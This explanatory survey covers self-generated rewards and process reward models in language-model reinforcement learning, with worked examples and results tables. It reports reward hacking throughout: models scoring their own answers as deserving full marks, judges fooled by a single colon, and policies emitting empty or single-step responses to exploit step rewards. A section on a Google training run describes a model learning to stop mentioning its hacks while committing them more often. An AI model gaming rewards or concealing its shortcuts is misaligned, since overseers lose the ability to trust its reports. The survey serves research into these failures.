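Models also tend to prefer their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) found that models scored their own texts above texts that human judges considered equally good, and that the preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own work. In GRPO, a preference that raised every score in a group by the same amount would do no harm, because the advantages would not change. But if the judge favours the responses most typical of its own style, the policy's responses become more alike,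 and if it gives every response the top score, the policy stops learning.

A policy can also learn to produce responses that the judge accepts even though they contain no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges often accepted a single colon, or an opening such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it. These judges only had to compare the response with a correct answer they were given, which a model judging its own work without ground-truth labels doesn't have.

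Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, tested self-judgement without criteria. In this toy study, Qwen3.5-2B answered 2,400 prompts, most of them about itself, and gave each answer a reward from 0 to 9. In half of the 60 runs, the model was simply asked for a rating. In the other half, it was told that it was in training and could use the reward to shape itself. All runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order.

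The runs produced models that behaved very differently. Some claimed to have feelings, one type declared its love for the universe, another expressed loyalty to the Party, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. Some praised their own answers as well structured and deserving full marks, which is reward hacking. Models that had always called themselves Qwen now gave other names, including "Llama-3" and "Guardian Angel of China". The claims about feelings are hard to interpret, partly because many of the trained models answered yes to almost any question.

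GRPO may help explain why the runs diverged. When Zhong asked the untrained model to rate its answers, 42 of the 71 replies that named a single number gave a 9. If 15 of 16 responses receive a 9 and one receives an 8, the 8 gets an advantage of −3.87. A small and possibly random difference in rating thus has a large effect on the update, and the updated model rates the next answers. Zhong did not test this explanation.

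### Replacing the judge with a hint

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, try to avoid these failures on open-ended tasks by doing without a judge. One model, the proposer, writes a question and a hint. A second model, the generator, answers once without the hint and once with it. The proposer's reward depends on how much less likely the hint makes the first answer:

δ = average over tokens of [log P(token | question) − log P(token | question, hint)],

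where each probability also depends on the preceding tokens. If the average log-probability is −0.40 without the hint and −0.90 with it, δ is 0.50. The reward also includes penalties for long hints and repetitive questions.

δ is meant to be large only if the question is hard for the generator and the hint provides information the generator lacked. The generator then trains with DPO to prefer the hinted answer to its original one, so that it learns to write such answers without the hint. Huang and colleagues use only the half of the pairs with the smaller δ, because very large shifts could make training unstable.

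But δ measures change, not improvement, so a confidently wrong hint can also make a good first answer look unlikely, and the method would then label the worse answer as the preferred one. Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method approaches the best possible policy if the questions cover enough ground and few pairs are in the wrong order. The proof therefore assumes that the method usually prefers the better answer, which is much of what a judge would otherwise have to establish.

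G-Zero's reported gains include 3.74 points on AlpacaEval and 5.21 points on AIME 2025, although it did not train on mathematics problems with known answers. In tests by Chu and colleagues, however, its performance began to decline after two rounds, while their own method, whose judge changed during training, kept improving for at least ten.

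## Rewards for single reasoning steps

A single grade for a whole response does not indicate which part of the reasoning to change. Process rewards instead give each step its own score, and a model that produces these scores is called a process reward model (PRM). Depending on the paper, the score estimates either the probability that a step is correct or the probability that the solution will still reach the right answer.

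Suppose a model has to find x² + 1, given that 3(x + 4) = 27. The correct solution is x = 5, so the answer is 26, but the model makes a mistake in its second step:

| Step | Text | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x + 4 = 9 | Yes |
| 2 | x = 6 | No |
| 3 | x² = 36 | Follows from step 2 |
| 4 | x² + 1 = 37 | Follows from step 3 |

An outcome reward gives the response 0. If other responses in the group are correct, GRPO makes every token of this one less likely, including those in the correct first step. With a process reward of 1 for step 1 and 0 for step 2, training could keep the first step and discourage the second. Steps 3 and 4 are harder to score because they do correct arithmetic on wrong values. Researchers often avoid this problem by recording only the first incorrect step, which here is step 2.

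Process rewards can also help when every response in a group is wrong, so outcome rewards provide no signal. Step scores can still distinguish a response that fails at its last step from one that fails at its first.

### Step scores from known answers

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI collected the first large set of step labels, about 800,000 from human annotators, and published it as PRM800K. Human labels are expensive, so later methods tried to derive step scores from the correct final answer alone.

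*Math-Shepherd* (2024) estimates the value of a step from what happens after it. A model completes the solution N times from that step, and a program compares each final answer with the gold label. The step's score is

(number of completions that reach the gold answer) / N,

or, in a stricter yes-or-no version, 1 if any completion reaches the gold answer and 0 otherwise. In the example, most completions from step 2 would end in 37, but one of eight might notice the mistake and reach 26. The wrong step would then score 0.125 in the first version and 1 in the second. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, make this objection: a step isn't necessarily correct just because a correct answer can follow it. The method is also slow, since a four-step solution with N = 8 takes 32 completions.

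PRIME (2025), short for *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, needs no extra completions. Its reward model is itself a language model, and the reward for a step is

β × Σ log [P(token | reward model) / P(token | reference model)],

summed over the tokens of the step. In training, the step rewards are added up, and the sigmoid of the total has to predict whether the final answer is correct. The total is a sum over tokens, so it divides into step rewards without any step labels. PRIME keeps updating the reward model on the policy's new responses, which requires gold labels throughout training.

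However, only the total has to be right. In the example, the reward model could reach a low total by penalising step 4 and leaving step 2 alone. Fan and colleagues tested a reward model of this type on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must find the first error in a solution or report that there is none. It covers four sets of mathematics problems, from school exercises to olympiads. The usual score is F1, the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones, so a model can't do well by calling everything correct. After training on 197,000 responses with outcome labels, the reward model averaged 41.5. The model it started from scored 63.8 before this training, when Fan and colleagues simply asked it to judge the steps.

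### FreePRM

*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler method, giving every step the same label as the final answer, correct or wrong. In the example, this would mislabel step 1 as wrong.

To limit the damage from such mistakes, the FreePRM model splits its prediction for each step into three probabilities: right (p_r), wrong (p_w) and "buffer" (p_b), which stands for uncertainty. For a step labelled correct, the loss is

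−log(p_r + β × p_b),

where β is 1 with probability p_b and 0 otherwise. For a step labelled wrong, p_w takes the place of p_r. Suppose the label says "correct" and the model predicts 0.3 for right, 0.2 for wrong and 0.5 for buffer. The loss is 0.22 if the buffer counts and 1.20 if it doesn't. The model can therefore partly ignore a doubtful label by assigning probability to the buffer. If the buffer always counted, the model could assign everything to it and learn nothing, which is why β is random.

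FreePRM averaged 53.0 on ProcessBench. A similar model trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels scored 28.9, and one trained on the human labels of PRM800K scored 56.5. Much of FreePRM's success seems to come from the last step, whose label is the most reliable because it contains the final answer. In an experiment with a fifth of the data, the random buffer raised the score from 28.5 to 34.3, and giving the last step three times the weight raised it to 49.1. With two fifths of the data, the score fell to 41.7. Results this erratic suggest that differences of a few points between reward models may mean little.

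### TIPS

Fan and colleagues' own method, Thinking-Induced Process Supervision (TIPS), trains a judge that writes out its reasoning:

1. The judge reads a question and a solution and writes an analysis.
2. It labels each step as valid or invalid.
3. It predicts whether the solution as a whole is correct.
4. It receives a reward of 1 if this last prediction matches the gold label, and 0 otherwise.
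5. GRPO updates the judge on several such attempts.

The step labels don't affect the reward. But GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so if checking the steps carefully leads to better predictions, training also makes careful checking more likely.

TIPS used only 3,200 labelled solutions to raise Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on ProcessBench from 63.8 to 77.7 and Qwen3-4B-Thinking's from 60.3 to 85.2. Prompted without further training, GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus scored about 79, and OpenAI's older reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. Training improved the instruct model's score by 13.9 points when it wrote out an analysis, but by only 0.7 points when it had to output the labels directly.

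Fan and colleagues also derive a lower bound on how much the analysis reveals about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ H(outcome before analysis) − H(prediction error) − H(outcome given the steps),

where H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose half of the solutions are correct and the judge can't tell which before its analysis, so the first term is 1 bit. If its final predictions are wrong 5% of the time, the second term is 0.29 bits. If the validity of the steps fully determines the outcome, the third term is 0, and the analysis must contain at least 0.71 bits of information about the steps.

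The bound does not guarantee that an analysis locates the error. An analysis that only concluded "there is an error somewhere" would also contain information about the steps and could satisfy the bound. Something similar happened with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose predictions of the outcome improved quickly while its ProcessBench score peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suspect that it learned a shortcut for recognising wrong solutions.

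The link between steps and outcomes is also weaker outside mathematics. On a benchmark of AI agents' actions, TIPS improved three models' average accuracy at finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 points. An agent can fail because it omitted an action or gathered too little evidence, in which case no single step is clearly wrong.

### Unsupervised process reward models

All of these methods require a way to tell which final answers are correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement too. Its method, uPRM, takes its training signal from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the marks "+" and "−" after each step.

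To score a guess about where the first error is, the software inserts a "+" after every step before it and a "−" after the step itself. It then adds up the log-probabilities of these marks:

S(j) = log P("−" after step j) + Σ log P("+" after step t), for all t < j.

If the guess is that there is no error, every step gets a "+". In the four-step example, suppose the model gives "+" a probability of 0.95, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.80 after the four steps, provided that all earlier marks are "+". The scores are then:

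| First error | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | log 0.05 | −3.00 |
| Step 2 | log 0.95 + log 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Step 3 | log 0.95 + log 0.40 + log 0.30 | −2.17 |
| Step 4 | log 0.95 + log 0.40 + log 0.70 + log 0.20 | −2.93 |
| None | log 0.95 + log 0.40 + log 0.70 + log 0.80 | −1.55 |

The highest score correctly identifies step 2. Picking the highest score for each solution separately is a simple form of model judging, and Gadetsky and colleagues use it as their baseline. uPRM adds three things:

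1. **Joint scoring.** The software puts about 13 marked solutions one after another in the same prompt and averages their scores. The marks on earlier solutions act as examples for later ones, so a set of guesses scores well if the marks are predictable from one another. Internal coherence maximisation relies on a similar idea.
2. **A correction.** The joint score can be misleadingly high if every solution has its first error in step 1, or if none has an error, because the model simply continues the pattern. A penalty applies when more than about three quarters of the guesses are of these two kinds.
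3. **A trained reward model.** A second version of the language model, with a small set of additional parameters, learns to predict the position of the first error. Its training maximises

average joint score + γ × average entropy of its predictions.

The reward model samples a position for each solution, and training makes positions with a high joint score more likely. The entropy term keeps the model from settling on one answer too soon. With γ = 1, the entropy of its predictions fell almost to zero by step 400, and with γ = 9 the predictions stayed nearly uniform. Gadetsky and colleagues chose γ = 3. Once trained, the reward model scores each solution separately.

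The training used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the solutions in PRM800K, but not their human labels. It took about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for a supervised version that learned from those labels.

### Finding errors and selecting answers

uPRM beat its baseline on all four ProcessBench problem sets. Its largest gain was in accuracy on flawed solutions to problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest set, where it scored 34% compared with the baseline's 19%. It still missed the first error in about two thirds of these solutions.

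The table compares average F1 scores from three papers. The models differ in size and age, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

| Judge or reward model | Labels used to train it as a judge | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, "+" or "−" only | None | 37.2 |
| uPRM, from the same model | None | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, written critiques and a vote | None | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Math-Shepherd's labels | Known answers | 28.9 |
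| FreePRM, 7 billion parameters | Known answers | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PRM800K | Human step labels | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted | None | 60.3 |
| TIPS, from the same model | Known answers | 85.2 |

According to Sun and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scores 52.2 when it writes several critiques and takes the majority verdict. This beats uPRM with the same underlying model on all four sets of problems, so uPRM's improvement of up to 15 points is over a weak form of model judging. In practice, uPRM has the advantage of being faster, because it can score a solution without writing anything.

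Reward models can also choose among a policy's answers. Gadetsky and colleagues used uPRM to guide a search in which several independent branches each keep their most promising partial solutions. With 256 attempts per question, the search was 6.9 points more accurate than majority voting for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 4.4 points more accurate for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For larger models, majority voting performed well, and the search made the results worse.

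In a simpler test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct answered each question eight times and a reward model picked one response. uPRM's picks were correct 60.1% of the time on average, compared with 60.0% to 60.8% for nine supervised reward models. At least one of the eight responses was correct for 69.1% of the questions. Math-Shepherd's own reward model scored 60.4% despite its low scores on ProcessBench, so this test is a poor measure of how well a reward model finds errors.

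TIPS shows the same mismatch. It raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's ProcessBench score by 25 points, but the model's accuracy at choosing among eight responses rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%. A judge can evidently identify a good solution even if it can't locate the exact error in a bad one.

### Step signals from the policy itself

uPRM's reward model has 14 billion parameters, while the policies it trains have at most 7 billion. Part of any improvement may therefore come from the larger model's knowledge. Other methods use the policy's own judgements or probabilities.

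*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies self-rewarding to individual steps. The model first learns to judge steps from annotated examples, so the method needs some labels at the start. At each point in a solution, it then writes several candidates for the next step, compares them, and continues from the one it judges best. The model trains on the resulting pairs of preferred and rejected steps before the next round. The candidates share all earlier steps, so the preference concerns only the new step, unlike a preference between whole responses.

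CoVo, a method from *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), looks at how the policy's expected answer changes during a solution. After each step, the software measures how probable the policy finds each of the final answers in the group. Two quantities follow:

- **Consistency** is the share of steps after which the response's own final answer is the most probable.
- **Volatility** is the position of the last step after which some other answer was more probable, divided by the number of steps.

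The reward favours high consistency and low volatility. In the four-step example, the policy might still expect 26 after step 1 but 37 after steps 2, 3 and 4. The response would then have a consistency of 0.75 and a volatility of 0.25. A correct solution that led the policy to expect 26 after every step would have values of 1 and 0, and a higher reward. A response that followed a misconception from its first step would get the same values and the same reward. The paper's analysis of convergence concerns the answer reached with higher consistency and lower volatility, which may not be correct.

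*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCOPE, which uses steps to improve the majority vote. SCOPE measures confidence at each token as the negative average log-probability of the k most likely tokens, which is high when one of them dominates. It averages this confidence over the tokens of each step, then over the steps, and weights the response's vote by the result. A short, uncertain step therefore lowers the weight more than it would in an average over all tokens. For example, if a 10-token step has a confidence of 4 and a 90-token step has a confidence of 14, the weight is 9 rather than 13.

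A confident minority can then outvote the majority. For example, two responses with a weight of 8 each total 16, while three with a weight of 5 each total 15. SCOPE also divides the responses into subgroups and gives each subgroup its own pseudo-label, chosen by a vote among responses drawn at random from the whole pool. Training can therefore reward more than one answer to a question on which the responses disagree.

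The table shows accuracy in percent on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, with each part of SCOPE alone and with both together.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 16.5 / 9.9 | 47.1 / 27.4 |
| Confidence weights only | 16.7 / 11.1 | 47.9 / 26.9 |
| Subgroups only | 20.4 / 11.8 | 47.7 / 28.4 |
| SCOPE | 22.5 / 14.9 | 52.7 / 31.0 |

Confidence weights alone changed the scores by at most 1.2 points, which is less than half a problem on a 30-problem test. They helped more when combined with subgroups. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SCOPE scored 4.8 points higher than majority voting on AIME 2024 but 1.3 points lower on MATH-500.

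SCOPE gives each whole response a reward of 1 or 0, depending on its final answer, so GRPO treats all of the response's steps alike. Step-wise confidence can therefore only improve the choice of pseudo-label, although Wang and colleagues credit it with correcting errors exactly where they occur. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SCOPE raised label accuracy from 25.4% to 30.7%.

### Stability and reward hacking

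Gadetsky and colleagues tested whether step rewards make reinforcement learning more stable by training three Qwen policies on problems from the MATH dataset. Each run lasted up to 532 training steps, with eight responses per question and a small KL penalty.

They had to combine the step scores into one reward for the whole response. Adding the scores would encourage a policy to write more steps, since each step increases the total. They instead used PURE, a 2025 method that rewards a response with approximately its lowest step score. A response with step scores of 0.95, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.70 would receive about 0.10.

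The table shows average accuracy in percent on MATH-500 and two other mathematics benchmarks. An asterisk marks scores from before reward hacking began.

| Policy | Gold reward | Supervised PRM | uPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8* | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | collapsed too early | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | collapsed too early | 48.6* |

uPRM did better than the gold reward with all three policies, by 4.1 points for the smallest and by less than 2 for the others. For the smallest policy, the supervised PRM also beat the gold reward before it collapsed. So the advantage over the gold reward doesn't come only from training the PRM without labels. More detailed rewards or the knowledge of a larger model could account for part of it.

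The difference in stability was larger. With the supervised PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within 50 steps and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after several hundred. Both learned to write only a line break or a few words, which the reward model scored at about 0.65. With uPRM, both mathematics models finished training with no sign of reward hacking.

After about 100 training steps, Qwen2.5-7B learned to exploit uPRM by writing one correct reasoning step and stopping. Asked for the sum of the solutions of |2n − 7| = 3, for example, it stated that 2n − 7 must be 3 or −3, and received a score of 0.99 without giving an answer. This works because the reward is the lowest step score, so a mistake in any further step can lower the reward and no further step can raise it.

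The supervised PRM learned from human labels, so its quick collapse is surprising. To find the reason, Gadetsky and colleagues used the same supervised procedure to train another reward model on labels from uPRM. The policy trained with this model gave no empty responses, but it still exploited the reward by writing the entire solution as one long step. The kind of hacking therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on the training procedure, though it is unclear why training on the human labels made empty responses score so well.

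In these experiments, steps were separated by blank lines, so a policy could change how many scores it received without improving its reasoning. It can't do this with an outcome reward, which is 0 for a response without an answer. Even so, adding gold rewards for 10% of the questions didn't reliably prevent or delay the hacking. When trained with the supervised PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed earlier with these gold rewards than without them.

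Step rewards can thus make training both more informative and easier to exploit. uPRM remained stable for longer than the supervised PRM, but these experiments did not compare uPRM with majority-vote or certainty rewards.

### Training pressure on written reasoning at Google

A policy can also change what it writes about its behaviour without changing the behaviour. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate the effect of putting direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run was not meant to test self-generated rewards, but the pressure acted on the text of the reasoning, as a process reward does.

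During training, language associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run without this pressure, after Google had hidden the reasoning, such language stayed about as frequent throughout. This suggests that the pressure taught the model to stop mentioning shortcuts rather than to stop taking them.

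A mathematical step reward penalises errors rather than admissions of shortcuts, so it won't necessarily have the same effect. Hiding a mistake is also harder when later steps depend on it. But a policy can raise its step scores by leaving out steps it is unsure of, much as Google's model left out mentions of its shortcuts. Once a policy has been trained on scores for its written reasoning, a rise in those scores is weak evidence that the reasoning has improved. Developers need a separate check, such as gold labels for a sample of questions.

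## What self-scoring does to a model's answers

Training a model on its own majority votes can make it more accurate than those votes were at the start. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on MATH-500, the accuracy of its majority answers (maj@64) rose from 66.4% to 85.2%, and even its single responses became more accurate than the starting model's majority answers. This is surprising because a majority vote only returns the answer a model already gives most often, so training on votes would be expected to make the model more consistent without raising its accuracy above that of its starting votes.

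There are two explanations of what this kind of training does. One describes how the most common answer to a single question takes over. That explanation accounts well for rising consistency, but it implies a ceiling at 66.4%. The other describes how training on some questions changes the answers to others through the combined update from a batch.

### How the majority answer takes over

He and colleagues start from the usual training objective, which is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy. The policy that maximises it has a simple form. Take each response's probability under the reference policy, multiply it by e^(reward/β), and rescale the results so that they sum to 1. With a majority-vote reward, the factor is e^(1/β) for responses that give the majority answer and 1 for all others. If these majority responses have a total probability of p, the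 new total is

p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

In terms of odds, p / (1 − p), a full update simply multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β).

Suppose the majority answer has a probability of 0.40 and β is 1. One full update multiplies its odds by 2.72, from 0.67 to 1.81, which raises its probability to 0.64. If the new policy then becomes the reference, a second full update raises the probability to 0.83 and a third to 0.93, whether the answer is right or wrong.

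A full update trains the model to the optimum while the rewards stay fixed. In practice, each step covers only part of that distance before the model samples new responses. If a step covered a tenth of the distance, the first one would raise the probability from 0.40 to about 0.42.

The derivation also resets the reference policy to the current policy at every step. Many training runs instead use a frozen copy of the starting model, which would keep the optimum in the example at 0.64 however long training lasted. The difference is small at the usual settings, because with β at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, a single full update multiplies the odds by e^25, or about 72 billion.

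### The convergence theorem

He and colleagues prove that repeated updates push the probability of the majority answer to 1. Their theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The majority answer stays the same throughout training.
2. Every update increases its probability.

The total probability of the other answers eventually shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) with each full update. In the example, it falls from 0.60 to 0.36, 0.17 and 0.07, and the ratio between successive values approaches 0.37. The final policy always gives the majority answer, but it can still reach that answer by different chains of reasoning, in the same proportions as at the start.

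The second assumption, as stated, is too weak to guarantee convergence to 1. A probability could increase at every step, from 0.40 to 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875 and so on, without ever passing 0.5. The proof in the paper's appendix uses a stronger condition, that every step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the full-update optimum. This guarantees convergence to 1, but more slowly than the theorem's stated rate unless the steps are full updates. With β at 1 and steps that cover a tenth of the distance, the remaining probability eventually shrinks by only about 6% per step.

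He et al. tested both assumptions by training on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 responses per step. The majority answer to each problem never changed. Its probability started between 7% and 15% and had passed 98% after 50 steps, so an answer can evidently become dominant from a very small lead.

Ordinary training uses far fewer responses, which makes the first assumption less likely to hold. An answer with a probability of 6.6%, the lowest of the four, is missing from 58% of groups of eight responses, and another answer wins the vote in those groups.

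The theorem covers only majority voting. For several certainty rewards, He and colleagues sketch a similar proof, which requires that a more probable response always receives a higher reward. Sequence probability meets this requirement, but the average log-probability per token does not when responses differ in length. A 100-token response in which each token has a 93% probability is less probable than a 50-token response in which each has a 90% probability, yet its average is higher. They acknowledge that self-certainty doesn't meet the requirement either. They have therefore proved their general claim, that all rewards of this kind sharpen the model's starting distribution, only for majority voting, though it is plausible for the other rewards.

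### Why sharpening can help

The theorem describes where training leads but not why the result should be better. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) had already addressed this. A model can't gain information by training on its own outputs, but it may rarely produce a good response even when it assigns that response its highest probability. Training can make the response easier to obtain.

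Greedy decoding can miss a model's most probable response. Suppose a response starts with token A 60% of the time and token B 40%. After A, two continuations are equally likely, so each complete response has a probability of 30%. After B, only one continuation is possible, so that response has a probability of 40%. Greedy decoding picks A first and misses it. With long responses, there can be a kind of generation–verification gap inside the model, because calculating the probability of any given response is easy but finding the most probable one can be computationally intractable.

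Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards the responses it scores highest by its own measure of certainty. They use "sharpening mechanism" for the separate, empirical phenomenon that those responses also tend to be the best. A paper by He and colleagues uses the same phrase for the training process itself, whether or not it helps.

In their main analysis, Huang and colleagues score a response by its log-probability under the frozen starting model. They call a model (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on at least a fraction 1 − ε of questions, it gives the starting model's most probable response with probability at least 1 − δ. In practice, a probability above one half is enough, because greedy decoding is then certain to find that response.

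Sharpening is harder when the starting model rarely produces its most probable response. If that response has a probability of one in a thousand, it takes about a thousand samples to see it once. Huang and colleagues average this number of samples over questions. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples and scores the starting model's responses needs more samples as this average grows. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can sometimes avoid needing so many samples.

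In tests of seven models on six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 responses often gave higher accuracy than greedy decoding. On MATH problems, Phi-3.5-Mini's correct responses had noticeably higher probabilities than its incorrect ones. These results suggest that sharpening a model toward its most probable responses helps on average, though not on every question.

### Training on one question at a time

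He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 random problems from MATH-500. Each run made 100 passes over its problem, with eight responses per pass. The reward was the average log-probability per token, so the experiment tests the general idea of sharpening, not the theorem about votes.

Training changed whether the greedy answer was correct in only 3 of the 25 runs. Two answers went from wrong to correct and one from correct to wrong. In the other 22 runs, the model only became more confident in the answer it already gave, whether correct or wrong. For the two problems it learned to solve, the response with the highest reward was usually correct even while the greedy answer was still wrong. This fits Huang and colleagues' explanation, since the model already gave a better response a high reward but greedy decoding did not find it.

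Training on one problem also changed the model's answers to others. He and colleagues chose six problems for which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong and trained on each separately. The training reinforced the errors, but the model began to answer two unseen problems correctly. These were the same two it had learned to solve when trained on them directly, so it already tended towards the right answers. The experiment shows that such transfer can happen but not how common it is.

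In a larger test, they selected 32 problems on which a wrong answer had received more than 40% of 64 votes. One or two pseudo-labels were correct at a few early steps, and none were correct after step 100. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved.

He et al. again attribute the absence of collapse to local changes in the model. But purely local changes would not improve its answers to other problems. Something useful must have carried over from problems with wrong labels, even if it was only a habit such as stating the answer in the expected format. The theorem considers each question separately, so it can't explain this carryover.

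### How a batch changes each answer

Wilson and colleagues argue that the individual question is the wrong unit to study. GRPO sums the updates for all questions in a batch and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a question's own update changed the responses to that question only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another question's update.

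A question's own update therefore has little influence in a large batch. With 64 or more questions, in all three models tested, it accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's responses to that question. With eight questions, its share ranged from 3% to 30%. When a model trains on a single question, as in the experiments by He and colleagues, the share is 100%. So the theorem best describes very small batches.

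Wilson and colleagues then looked at 76 questions in Qwen3-4B-Base's first training batch for which the majority answer was wrong. They estimated that updating on the whole batch with majority-vote rewards would make correct answers more likely on 82% of these questions. The questions' own wrong labels had very little effect. The update from the rest of the batch aligned with the update that gold labels would have produced on these questions about as well as it did when the whole batch had gold labels.

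### When wrong labels cancel

Other questions in the batch also have wrong labels, so the result depends on how the errors add up. If 100 arrows of equal length are placed end to end, they reach 100 lengths from the start when they all point the same way, but typically only about 10 when they point in random directions. Similarly, errors in an update build up quickly if they push the parameters in a common direction and mostly cancel if they don't. Error coherence measures how much the errors share a direction.

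The update from majority votes has one part that lies along the gold update and another at right angles to it. If the first part is smaller than the gold update, the model learns more slowly, much as it would with a lower learning rate. The second part changes the direction of learning. Wilson and colleagues divide its length by the length of the gold update and call the result misdirection. In words,

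misdirection² = share of wrong labels × (size of one error / size of one gold update)² × (build-up of errors / build-up of gold updates).

In symbols,

R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share of them with a wrong majority answer. The error on one such question has typical length s_e, and the gold update for one question has typical length s_g. The error coherence ρ_e is the average alignment between errors on different questions, and ρ_g is the same quantity for gold updates.

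The table shows the misdirection if 40% of the labels are wrong, errors and gold updates are equally large, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to a value Wilson and colleagues measured. The figures in brackets are the resulting angles between the two updates if the part along the gold update keeps its full length.

| Questions in the batch | Unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | Coherent errors (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
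| 256 | 0.26 (14°) | 0.45 (24°) |
| 2,560 | 0.09 (5°) | 0.41 (22°) |

A larger batch can make the misdirection as small as desired when errors are unrelated, but coherent errors keep it at or above ε × (s_e / s_g) × √(ρ_e / ρ_g), which is 0.40 in this example.

Random mistakes in gold rewards are a simple case of unrelated errors. If each reward is flipped with probability ε, a correct response gets 1 − ε on average and a wrong one gets ε. The difference between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2ε, and the expected update shrinks by the same factor. Flipping 30% of the rewards makes the expected update 40% as long without changing its direction, and flipping 50% reduces it to zero.

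*Rate or Fate?* (2026) allows different error rates for correct and wrong responses. Its measure, J, is the share of correct responses that receive a reward minus the share of wrong responses that do. As Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, perfect learning is possible when J is positive, and training collapses when J is negative. When both error rates equal ε, J is 1 − 2ε, the same factor as above.

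Wang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error of a model trained with DPO on majority votes, for questions with two possible answers. One term in the bound is the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is wrong, and collecting more responses or questions does not reduce it. The bound counts wrong labels regardless of whether their effects cancel, so the actual error could be much lower.

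### Measurements on five models

To measure the errors, Wilson and colleagues sampled 16 responses per question. For each response, they calculated the parameter change that would make it more likely and compressed the result to 65,536 numbers. They could then work out the update any reward would have produced from the same responses. They compared updates by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.

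Even two gold updates don't point in exactly the same direction if they come from different questions. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the questions into halves and compared the vote update from one half with the gold update from the other. Agreement between the gold updates from the two halves served as the ceiling. They also estimated what the cosine would be in a very large batch:

corrected cosine = cos(vote, gold) / √(cos(gold, gold) × cos(vote, vote)),

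where every cosine compares different halves. Estimates can come out slightly above 1 because of sampling error.

| Model | Gold and gold | Vote and gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
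| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

With a large enough batch, the vote update would point in almost the same direction as the gold update on all five models. The evidence is strongest for the Qwen models. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the interval still allows an angle of up to 23° between the two updates. Real batches are finite, and on the questions Wilson and colleagues could compare for Qwen3-4B-Base, the angle was about 22° at the start of training and 14° after 20 steps.

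Errors on different questions were nearly unrelated. On Qwen3-4B-Base, their average cosine similarity was between 0.0002 and 0.0004, about the same as for random rewards. For gold updates, the average was 0.022 on questions with a correct majority answer and 0.007 on questions with a wrong one.

### Errors that follow a rule

Wilson and colleagues also compared different rewards on the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one test, they flipped gold rewards at random. In another, they flipped a similar share, but chose the rewards for the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones.

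| Reward | Wrong rewards | Error coherence | Corrected cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips, 20% | 20.4% | 0.0012 | 1.011 |
| Random flips, 30% | 30.8% | 0.0002 | 1.036 |
| Flips by length, 10% | 9.7% | 0.0483 | 0.773 |
| Flips by length, 20% | 20.4% | 0.0428 | 0.287 |
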